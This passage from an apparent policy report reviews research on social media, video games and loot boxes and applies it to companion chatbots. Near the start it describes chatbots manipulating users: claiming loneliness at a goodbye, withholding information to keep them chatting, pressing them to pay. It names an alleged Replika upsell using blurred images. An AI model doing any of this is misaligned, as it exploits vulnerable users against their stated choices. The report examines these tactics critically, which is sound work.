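Companies can reply that memory, warmth and constant availability are what make a chatbot useful. Common Sense Media partly agrees, even in its harsh assessment of Character.AI, saying that the app can give teenagers a place to discuss things they are not ready to raise with the people around them, help them think about friendships, and encourage creative writing. Removing a feature can also hurt users. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play.

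Banning features by name would remove good uses along with bad ones. A more precise test is whether a feature works against a choice the user has already expressed, such as by saying goodbye, setting a time limit, turning off notifications or asking a character to stop flirting.

| Feature | Works with her choice | Works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed feelings | Plays a sad character in a story she is writing | Says it will be lonely when she leaves |
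| Memory | Uses her exam date in a study plan she requested | Mentions her loneliness after she has said good night |
| Message sent first | Sends a reminder she asked for | Writes after she has turned notifications off |
| Follow-up question | Asks which essay she means | Raises a new subject after her goodbye |
| Streak | Counts days towards a goal she set | Threatens a loss during a break she planned |
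| Paid boost | Explains the price when she asks | Repeats an offer she has declined |
| Romantic role-play | Keeps to a story that an adult user chose | Returns to flirting after she has asked it to stop |

Outsiders can apply this test without knowing what is good for a particular user. They can use a test account to state a choice and count how often the product complies, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes. The test is also compatible with revealed preference, because a user's decision to leave is also a choice.

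The hook in the experiment withheld information, so users could learn it only by staying. People do not always mean a goodbye literally, and a friend may well remember something as they part, but a chatbot can include anything useful in its farewell, and the user can read it and go.

A student's stated choices can also conflict. ChatGPT's Study Hours let a teenager or a linked parent set new chats to start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a student can get around this by deleting a short prefix or choosing "Show me the answer". A student who wants to learn at four in the afternoon may just want to finish her work at ten that night. An app could respect both wishes by letting her change the setting at any time but applying the change from the next day.

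The test will miss many cases, because most conversations in De Freitas's data contained no farewell, and a chatbot can hold someone's attention so well that she never tries to leave. It also does not settle what a company should allow when a 14-year-old asks for romantic role-play and never objects, or when a character tells her it is human. Those cases need separate rules on age and honesty.

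## What research on social media found about use and wellbeing

Social media companies have made money from users' attention since the mid-2000s, long enough for economists to test whether people are better off without their platforms. In the best studies, researchers paid randomly chosen people to quit a platform or compared places that a platform reached at different times. Almost everyone in these studies was an adult.

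### Paying people to quit

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, report an experiment with Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. For the four weeks before the midterm elections of November 2018, they randomly assigned 580 people to deactivate their accounts in return for $102, and 1,081 to carry on as usual. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

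Several weeks after they were free to return, participants who had spent a month off Facebook still used it about 23% less than the comparison group, and they put a lower price on their accounts than before. Perhaps the month away had broken a habit, or had shown them that they missed Facebook less than they expected. Either way, the price they first put on their accounts is a poor measure of what Facebook was worth to them.

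Two of the researchers then helped to run a far larger experiment with Meta's cooperation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five more weeks off the platform. Before and after the six weeks, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

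Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The researchers measured 61 outcomes, most of them political, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would look significant by chance. After the correction, the Facebook result remained significant, but the Instagram result did not meet the standard they had set in advance. An effect of 0.060 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. Psychological treatments, such as courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average.

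Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. The result fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and differences this large between the groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time. On Facebook, by contrast, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger people. Heavy users of either platform did not gain significantly more than light users.

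About a quarter of the participants let the researchers record which apps they used. People who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone time fell by only 9 minutes a day. Those who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. If quitting Instagram made them happier, the reason was probably something about Instagram itself, since they spent no more time offline.

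These results describe people who quit alone while their friends stayed. They also come from volunteers, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A student who leaves Facebook on her own may miss party invitations that her friends still post there, so her experience doesn't show how the platform affects a whole community. To study that effect, researchers need a community that gets the platform all at once. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded college by college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey of American students.

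The researchers compared changes in mental health at colleges that got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. For example, if an index of poor mental health rose by 0.12 SD at a college that got Facebook during the year and by 0.035 SD at one still waiting, the estimated effect would be 0.12 − 0.035 = 0.085 SD. Subtracting the second figure removes the rise that would have happened at the first college anyway. Lasting differences between the colleges cancel out, as do events that affect all students alike. The method fails if mental health was already changing at different rates at the two colleges, so the researchers checked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived.

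The study's actual estimate was also 0.085 standard deviations, which corresponds to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression on the PHQ-9 scale.

| Platform and period | People | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 US adults | Quitting for four weeks, or carrying on | About 0.09 SD better after quitting |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 US adults | Quitting for six weeks, or for one | 0.060 SD better after quitting |
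| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 US adults | Quitting for six weeks, or for one | 0.041 SD better after quitting |
| Facebook, 2004–2006 | US college students, over 430,000 survey answers | Colleges with Facebook, or still waiting for it | 0.085 SD worse after its arrival |

Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made students compare themselves with their peers. The effect was larger among students who had more reason to feel left out because they lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, a common subject of posts at the time. The researchers found no significant evidence that Facebook harmed students by disrupting their other activities.

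Facebook in 2004 was simpler than today's platforms. It had profiles and lists of friends but, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, no feed of content and no general photo sharing. If social comparison caused the harm, a stream of friends' holiday pictures could well make it worse. But students may have learned since then to take such pictures less seriously.

### Using a platform more than one wants to

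People can be slightly better off without a platform and still use it every day. One possible reason is weak self-control. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. One randomly chosen group got an app that let them set their own daily time limits, which they could loosen only from the next day. They had no financial reason to use it, and people content with their habits would have no use for such limits. Yet the group's time on social media and similar apps fell by about 16% over twelve weeks.

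Another group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 39% less while the payments lasted and still used them less in the following weeks, which suggests that use is habit-forming. From these responses, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on it. Unlike the effect of the voluntary limits, this estimate depends on their economic model.

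Few people want to give up social media altogether. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of self-control tools for Facebook, notes that most users have narrower aims, such as scrolling less through the newsfeed without spending less time in a university group. When people quit completely in an experiment, the measured effect combines the benefits of losing the newsfeed with the costs of losing the group.

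People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked about 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If their fellow students stayed, they wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But TikTok users would have paid $28, and Instagram users $10, for a deactivation that covered both themselves and the other students at their university.

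If a student would need to be paid $59 to quit a platform on her own but would pay $28 for everyone to quit, much of the $59 is compensation for being left out, a harm that the platform creates. The $59 figure by itself would make her look like a satisfied customer. Staying may be the best choice open to her, so her problem is not self-control, and a time limit would not help.

The content a platform chooses can also differ from what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for about 800 users in February 2023 with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall but did not prefer its political posts. Those posts were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. When the researchers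 re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the hostility fell, but users might have seen fewer opposing views. The study covered adults and measured satisfaction with posts, so it provides little evidence about wellbeing.

### The dispute about teenagers

In the United States, the number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, and teenagers' mental health also worsened. The psychologist Jean Twenge blamed smartphones and social media in *iGen* (2017). The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the same case to a wider public in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) and argued for keeping children off social media until 16. Three other psychologists, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Candice Odgers, think the evidence is much weaker than Twenge and Haidt claim.

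Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 American and British adolescents. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, and eating potatoes regularly had almost as strong a negative association. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls. Haidt put the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.2.

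A correlation *r* explains a share *r*² of the variation, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4%, ten times the figure Orben and Przybylski reported. Both percentages sound tiny. But suppose 15% of girls are depressed, scores follow a bell curve, and we compare girls whose use is 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above average with girls whose use is 1 SD below it.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Depressed among heavy users | Depressed among light users |
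|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.4% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 23% | 10% |

From the second row, one side can correctly say that 96% of the variation is unrelated to social media, and the other that heavy users are more than twice as likely to be depressed. Much of the public argument about whether the correlation is "small" is between people describing the same result in different ways.

The disagreement about causes is more serious. Odgers (2024), reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Studies that follow the same teenagers over time have tended to find even weaker links than surveys that compare different teenagers. Haidt answers that both kinds of study miss harm to whole groups. A girl without an Instagram account may also be lonely if all her classmates socialise there, and she will then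 look no better off than the girls who use it. The studies by Braghieri and Bursztyn give this argument some support, though only for college students.

Experiments have not ended the dispute. Ferguson (2024) averaged 27 of them and found a benefit of 0.088 SD from using less social media, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that some of the experiments lasted only days, too short for people to stop missing their phones. Yet 0.088 SD is within the 0.06 to 0.09 SD range found by the large Facebook studies. The two sides disagree less about the size of the average effect than about whether an effect of that size matters and whether it can be applied to a 13-year-old.

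More surveys that compare heavy and light users, or follow the same people over time, will not help much to show how social media use affects wellbeing. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues used the data from their experiment to calculate what they would have concluded without it, and both methods gave wrong answers. The errors went in both directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. Correcting the correlations by a fixed amount is therefore unlikely to work, since they may understate the harm as easily as overstate it.

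Researchers on both sides of the debate take age seriously. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again at about 19 for both sexes. An Australian cohort study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed young people from age 12 to 18. Those who spent more than two hours a day on social media had a higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later, and the estimated risk was greatest at 12 and 13. Xinhua's *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (2026) reports a survey of Australians aged 10 to 15 in which those who had started younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Parents who allow an early start may differ from other parents in many other ways, so the survey doesn't establish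 the protective effect that the title suggests.

The evidence supports a small average harm from social media among adults and does not rule out a larger one among girls in early adolescence. It does not establish that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, about six times the effect of five weeks on Instagram for the same age group. Nobody knows how much of that difference using Instagram throughout adolescence would account for.

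### Experiments on minors

Very few researchers have randomly assigned minors to use less social media. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 89 Danish families, who had 181 children. For two weeks, half the families handed in their smartphones and limited leisure screen time to three hours a week per person. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with the other families. That is several times the effect that leaving Facebook had on adults. But the average child was about nine, the limit covered all leisure screen time, not just social media, and the parents who filled in the questionnaires knew which group they were in.

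Other experiments test a single feature of social media. Kleemans and colleagues (2018) showed 144 Dutch girls aged 14 to 18 either ordinary Instagram pictures or versions edited to make the people in them more attractive. The edited pictures lowered the girls' satisfaction with their own bodies, especially among those who tended to compare themselves with others. Lee and colleagues (2020) had teenagers use a staged social network and controlled how many likes they received. Teenagers who got few likes felt more rejected and thought worse of themselves. Both experiments measured reactions within minutes, so neither shows the effects of repeated exposure over a year.

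In January 2026, Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer announced a trial that should tell us more. They plan to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the English city of Bradford. An app limits one group to an hour of social media a day and blocks it at night. The researchers assign pupils to the limit together with others in their year, so friends in the same year cut down at the same time. This addresses Haidt's objection that quitting alone is different from quitting with friends.

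### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the rule took effect with those they gave three months after it did.

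| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The regulator's survey found no change in wellbeing, self-esteem, distress, sleep or time with friends. The share of children using social media fell by only 4.4 percentage points, and most went on using it, so this result is not evidence that social media is harmless. Even if every child who stopped had improved by half a standard deviation (SD), the average would have risen by only 0.02 SD, which is too small for the survey to detect. The smallest change in average scores it could confirm was 0.09 SD.

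The rule failed to reduce use mainly because the platforms barely checked ages. Half the children with accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found a similar result. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that daily use held steady at 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. Since the oldest group was free to use the platforms, the difference suggests the rule may have had a small effect on 14- and 15-year-olds.

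Fewer children now think that everyone is on social media or that those who aren't are missing out, which is more encouraging for supporters of the rule. If quitting is hard mainly because others stay, a law can help by getting everyone to quit together. But publicity could have caused the change in beliefs as easily as the rule itself. The fall in parents' awareness is a drawback, since a child who hides her account may also hide the trouble she meets there.

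Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, though they used messaging apps and online games more often. So few children stopped using social media that a large move to chatbots was never likely.

### What the companies measured

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published leaked internal slides in which Instagram staff wrote that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slides reported what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

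In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta. The filing describes Project Mercury, an experiment Meta ran in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and told staff that press coverage of the company had biased the results. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

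The objection has some merit, since people who know they have quit Facebook may report what they expect to feel. But published experiments have the same weakness and found effects in the same direction. In the autumn of the same year, Meta took part in the election study under an agreement that it could not block publication, and that study found an improvement of 0.060 SD. Whatever Project Mercury measured, the lasting effect on adults was probably small. The episode matters more as evidence about the company's incentives, because Meta could end an unwelcome study that outsiders saw only because of a lawsuit.

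An internal Meta email from 2018, cited in a complaint that US states filed in 2023, put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, a document that listed average daily time on Instagram as rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. He testified that these figures were a check for senior managers, not goals. Either way, managers were tracking minutes per day years after researchers had shown that users did not want to spend part of that time.

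In 2024 NPR read passages that Kentucky's lawyers had failed to black out properly in a complaint against TikTok. The passages described a prompt that TikTok showed teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In an internal test, the prompt cut their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. The company kept it, and judged its success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok.

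### What carries over to chatbots

Some of these findings depend on features that chatbots lack. Students at American colleges seem to have suffered from seeing how their peers lived, and the teenagers in Lee's experiment suffered from a public count of their likes. A chatbot doesn't show users how their peers live or display their messages to an audience. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021), an economic model, suggests that people put up with reading others' posts partly to win attention for their own. Chatbot users don't have to do this, because a chatbot replies to every user from the first message.

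The collective trap should also be weaker for AI than for social media. A student who deletes a companion app won't miss invitations from her friends, as she might if she deleted Instagram, so keeping the app is better evidence that she wants it. Schoolwork may be an exception, because a student whose classmates use ChatGPT to polish their essays may feel that she has to use it too, even if she would prefer that nobody did.

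Problems of self-control could arise with any product that is always at hand, even one without an audience. But each reply costs a chatbot company money, so it has less reason than a social network to cause these problems and more reason to offer time limits that work.

The gap between what holds people's attention and what they want could be wider with a chatbot than on a feed. Twitter's ranking could only choose among posts that other people had written, but a chatbot writes each reply for one reader, and a company that trains it on users' reactions can shape every sentence.

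The largest difference between social media and chatbots is that a chatbot takes the place of the other person in the conversation. People who quit Facebook can still call the friends they had there, but a lonely teenager who quits a companion chatbot loses the one she was talking to. She may then turn to her family, to TikTok or to nobody. Researchers can't predict which from the social media studies, but they can use the same method to find out. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid people to stop using AI, with a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 SD. Detecting an effect as small as Facebook's would require thousands of people in each group.

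## What research on video games found about playtime and spending

A social network funded by ads earns more when people stay longer. In many video games, revenue doesn't depend on playtime in this way. One person can play Fortnite for years without paying, while another spends hundreds of dollars on a game in an evening. Researchers can therefore study separately whether long hours harm players and whether the way a game charges them does.

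### Hours of play

Most older studies relied on players' own estimates of their hours, which are often wrong. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) used play records from seven publishers, including Nintendo and Electronic Arts. They linked six weeks of play by 38,935 adults to three rounds of questions about mood and life satisfaction. They then compared each player's answers over time to see whether the player felt better or worse after a fortnight of playing more than usual.

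On average, an extra hour of play a day predicted a rise in mood of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale and a fall in life satisfaction of 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither result was distinguishable from zero. The researchers estimated that a typical player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

People's reasons for playing mattered more than how long they played. When players' enjoyment rose by one point on a seven-point scale, their life satisfaction was 0.18 points higher over the next fortnight. When their sense of playing under pressure rose by one point, it was 0.11 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Both effects are small. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 703 American adults who played 150 Nintendo games.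 Hours played did not predict wellbeing over any period from an hour to a year. Players who thought gaming fitted well into their lives felt better, but this may be because contented people view most of their habits favourably.

The publishers in the larger study emailed more than five million players, and no game had a response rate above 3%. Participants who dropped out during the study were younger and less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. The median age was 34, and nobody was under 18.

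### Japan's console lotteries

During the pandemic, Japanese shops had too few Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles to meet demand, so they held lotteries for the right to buy one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared winners with losers, using 8,192 survey responses from entrants aged 10 to 69. Winners played roughly half an hour a day more than losers. Winning a lottery reduced psychological distress by about 0.18 standard deviations for the Switch and about 0.08 for the PlayStation 5.

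Some losers found a console elsewhere, so the effect of owning one is larger than the effect of winning:

effect of owning = effect of winning ÷ increase in ownership caused by winning.

The researchers estimated the effect of owning a Switch at 0.60 SD. Dividing the 0.18 SD effect of winning by this estimate implies that winning raised ownership by about 30 percentage points.

Across the whole survey, people who gamed more were, if anything, slightly more distressed. That correlation alone would have been misleading, because the lottery result suggests that distress, or something that goes with it, leads people to play, and that playing helps.

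However, the benefit may not come from time spent playing. Winning the chance to buy a scarce console during a lockdown may please someone before she switches it on, and an extra hour on a game she already owns may do much less for her. The gains also shrank beyond three hours of play a day. Younger people benefited more than older people from the Switch but less from the PlayStation. Egami and colleagues suggest that families often play the Switch together, whereas a teenager typically plays the PlayStation alone, which may cause arguments at home. They did not ask people why they played, so their study shows that the kind of play matters but provides no direct evidence about motivation.

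### Gaming disorder

A minority of players do come to harm. The World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder as a diagnosis in 2018. A person has the disorder if she has lost control over her gaming, puts it ahead of other parts of her life and keeps playing despite the consequences. This pattern must seriously impair her schooling or relationships, and must normally last at least a year. The definition does not specify a number of hours of play.

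In *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*, Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) surveyed Germans aged 10 to 17 every year. By their questionnaire, 2.9% met the criteria for gaming disorder in 2019, 6.5% in 2023 and 3.9% in 2024. Between 23% and 36% of those who met the criteria in one year still met them the next. Stress and longer hours of play predicted new cases.

Estimates of how common gaming disorder is depend heavily on the definition. American psychiatrists have proposed criteria that require any five of nine symptoms. *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) found that these criteria identified more cases among young Swiss men than the World Health Organization's did. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports a median prevalence of 6.2% across published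 meta-analyses.

Even very long hours do not identify which players have gaming problems. *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers* (Bediou, Cekic and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data on 3,434 Singaporean pupils from 2007 to 2009. On average, the heaviest players, about a quarter of the pupils, reported playing 57 hours a week but scored only 3.2 out of 10 for symptoms of problematic gaming. Over two years, changes in these players' hours explained 7% of the variation in their symptom changes, while changes in impulsivity explained 11%. Changes in hours explained more, 12%, among pupils who did not usually play at the start.

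The average effect that Vuorre and colleagues found is consistent with play harming a minority of players. If an extra hour of play a day lowered life satisfaction by one point for 4% of players, about the rate of gaming disorder in Germany, and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.04 points, which is exactly their estimate.

### How a loot box takes money

A loot box is a purchase whose contents the buyer learns only after paying. *Beyond loot boxes* gives the example of sealed "weapon cases" in the shooting game Counter-Strike, which may hold something rare and valuable or something worthless.

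The fantasy game Genshin Impact adds several steps to the purchase. According to a US government complaint summarised by the Federal Trade Commission, a player first buys a bundle of virtual currency with real money, then has to exchange it more than once, at awkward rates, before she can open a box with a randomly drawn prize. The most powerful heroes come only from these boxes, and the game promotes particular heroes for a limited time, so a player who draws something else has a reason to buy again quickly.

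Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the hero a player wants. On average she will need 100 boxes, or $200. The chance that she still doesn't have the hero after *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 boxes, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300, when she will have spent $600. This is hard to see from the $2 price, especially when the game states it in crystals. Opening 300 boxes can be quick, so a limit on playing time would do little to protect her.

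### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more serious gambling problems. Early surveys recruited people who knew what the study was about, which could have attracted gamblers. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) avoided this by recruiting 1,172 gamers who did not know the study's aims. The link remained and explained about 5% of the variation. In *Adolescents and loot boxes*, a survey of older teenagers, it explained 12%. Teenagers who had bought loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for problem gambling as those who had not.

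Researchers dispute what causes the link between loot box spending and problem gambling. Loot boxes may introduce players to gambling. People who already gamble too much may also be drawn to loot boxes because they work like gambling, as *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* acknowledges. Or some people may overspend on everything in a game, including loot boxes.

After the publisher of Heroes of the Storm removed loot boxes, problem gamblers spent less in the game, according to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*. This tested the explanation that they overspend on everything, since they could have moved the money to other items. The result suggests that random prizes attract them in particular, but it weakened under a stricter statistical test and cannot show whether loot boxes create new gamblers. To study that question, Brooks and Clark (2023)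 followed young adults for six months. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling, though an appetite for risk could explain both behaviors.

Companies that sell loot boxes earn a good deal from customers with gambling problems, which gives them a financial interest in customers who cannot stop, whether or not loot boxes cause those problems. Close and colleagues (2021) pooled survey data on loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of all spending. This implies that they spent, on average, about 19 times as much as the other buyers. Nearly a third of these top spenders were problem gamblers, and high earners did not dominate the group. *Loot box engagement*, a review of the research, warns that the underlying samples contained too many people with gambling problems, so the true share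 of problem gamblers may be lower.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

A game company can charge players unfairly even when its sales involve no element of chance. Fortnite's publisher, Epic Games, sells costumes and dance moves at fixed prices. In December 2022 it agreed to pay $520 million to settle two cases, $275 million for violating children's privacy and $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led to charges when players were trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Until 2018, children could buy virtual currency on a parent's stored card without the parent's consent. When parents disputed the charges with their bank, Epic locked the accounts, and families lost access to everything they had bought.

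The agency also alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and used internal tests to make the cancel and refund buttons harder to find. If so, Epic used ordinary product testing to earn more from purchases made by mistake, which are not evidence of what players wanted.

In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges over its loot boxes and its handling of children's data. The settlement requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 buys a loot box. The company must also publish the odds and the exchange rates for its virtual currency, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. None of these terms limits playing time. Two of the five commissioners dissented from three of the counts, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman days later.

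States and private groups brought the main legal challenges to loot boxes in 2026. On 25 February, New York sued Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike, over loot boxes that the state's attorney general called "quintessential gambling" (Reuters, *New York sues video game developer Valve*, 2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz writes in *New York and Washington take on the final boss of loot boxes* that the claim rests on the state's constitution and criminal law. The firm adds that earlier suits over trading card packs failed because the buyers had not suffered a gambling loss, so the courts never decided whether such packs are gambling.

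In response to a lawsuit by the New York Attorney General, Valve argues that mystery boxes have long existed in shops as well as games, and it defends players' freedom to transfer the items they win (Sports Litigation Alert, *Valve Responds to the New York Attorney General Lawsuit*, 2026). Selling these items lets players recover some of their money, but it also gives the random prizes a cash value, which makes the boxes more like lottery tickets.

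In May, two child-safety groups asked the FTC to investigate Roblox, a gaming platform popular with young children. They say it obscures the exchange rate between dollars and its virtual currency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advocacy Groups Seek FTC Probe Into Roblox for Kid Spending* (2026). The FTC does not have to act on the request. A lawsuit in California concerns playtime as well as spending, since it accuses Epic, Roblox and Microsoft of addicting children to games. Law360's *Roblox Addiction Judge Wonders 'Where We Are As A Society'* describes a hearing on whether the case must go to private arbitration.

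### China's limits on playing time

China has regulated playtime more strictly than any other country. From November 2019 it limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule using seven billion hours of Chinese play. The data came from Unity, a company that makes game-development software. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily each week rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it. Many countries without such a rule saw similar increases, so the rule probably did not backfire. The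 researchers also found no fall in heavy play after the 2021 rule.

The data did not include players' ages, which is a serious weakness. Tencent, China's largest games company, said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in 2020. If their share was the same in the Unity games, and every minor had stopped playing in November 2019, average play per account would have fallen by about six minutes a week. Average play rose by about seven minutes, but even if every minor had stopped playing, an ordinary increase in adults' play could have hidden the effect.

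Later evidence that separates minors from adults suggests that the stricter rule did reduce minors' play. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare changes among minors with changes in a group outside the rule. Minors' gaming fell sharply, though many still broke the limit. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that their internet use fell by 56 minutes a day. Yet Wang found no detectable improvement in grades, no clear increase in study time, and some signs of worse mental wellbeing. In 2022, the government-run industry body declared minors' gaming addiction "basically resolved" because over 75% of young gamers now played for less than three hours a week, according to *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (The China Project, 2022). That figure measures playing time, which does not define gaming disorder.

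The limits cost the companies little. According to Fortune (2021), Tencent has said that minors bring in less than 3% of its gaming receipts in China. Minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime, so an hour of a minor's play earned Tencent less than half as much as an average hour.

### Payments in companion apps

Research on video games gives good reason to doubt that a teenager who spends two hours a day with a chatbot is worse off than one who spends twenty minutes. It is more useful to know whether a teenager enjoys the time, can stop, and still does other things. Researchers also need to check whether chatbots harm a minority of users.

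The finding about spending applies less directly to companion apps, because they charge in several ways. With a flat subscription of $9.99 a month, even the most attached user pays no more than any other subscriber, so a small group cannot supply half the income by spending 19 times as much as everyone else. That limit disappears once an app adds uncapped purchases, as Character.AI began to do in 2026.

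| What the app sells | Closest equivalent in a game | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| More messages | Coins in an arcade machine | Whether there is a monthly limit on spending |
| A picture or outfit the user chooses | A Fortnite costume | Whether the price is in real money and refunds are easy |
| A random picture | A loot box | The odds, and the likely cost of getting the one she wants |
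| Affection or a romantic relationship | None | Whether the character itself presses her to pay |

When a company sells messages, users who spend more time chatting also spend more money. If 100 messages cost $5, a user who sends 3,000 a month pays $150, and the people who pay most are those who most need someone to talk to. Hours of use would then be a reasonable measure of financial harm, though still a poor measure of loneliness.

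The sale of affection is the hardest case because the remedies in the Epic and Genshin cases address accidental purchases, hidden prices and misleading odds. A user who pays for a character's love may know the price and intend to buy. The pressure comes from the conversation, in which the same character can act as both friend and salesperson. In January 2025, three advocacy groups alleged in a complaint to the FTC that Replika, which is officially for adults, did something similar by sending users blurred romantic images that led to an offer of the paid version when tapped.

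A regulator could deal with such pressure by separating selling from conversation. Developers could list prices on a page that the user opens herself, and prevent characters from mentioning payment or becoming colder when she declines. Testers could check compliance by refusing an offer and comparing the character's replies before and after, much as researchers checked replies to goodbyes.

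## Experiments on chatbot use, loneliness and wellbeing

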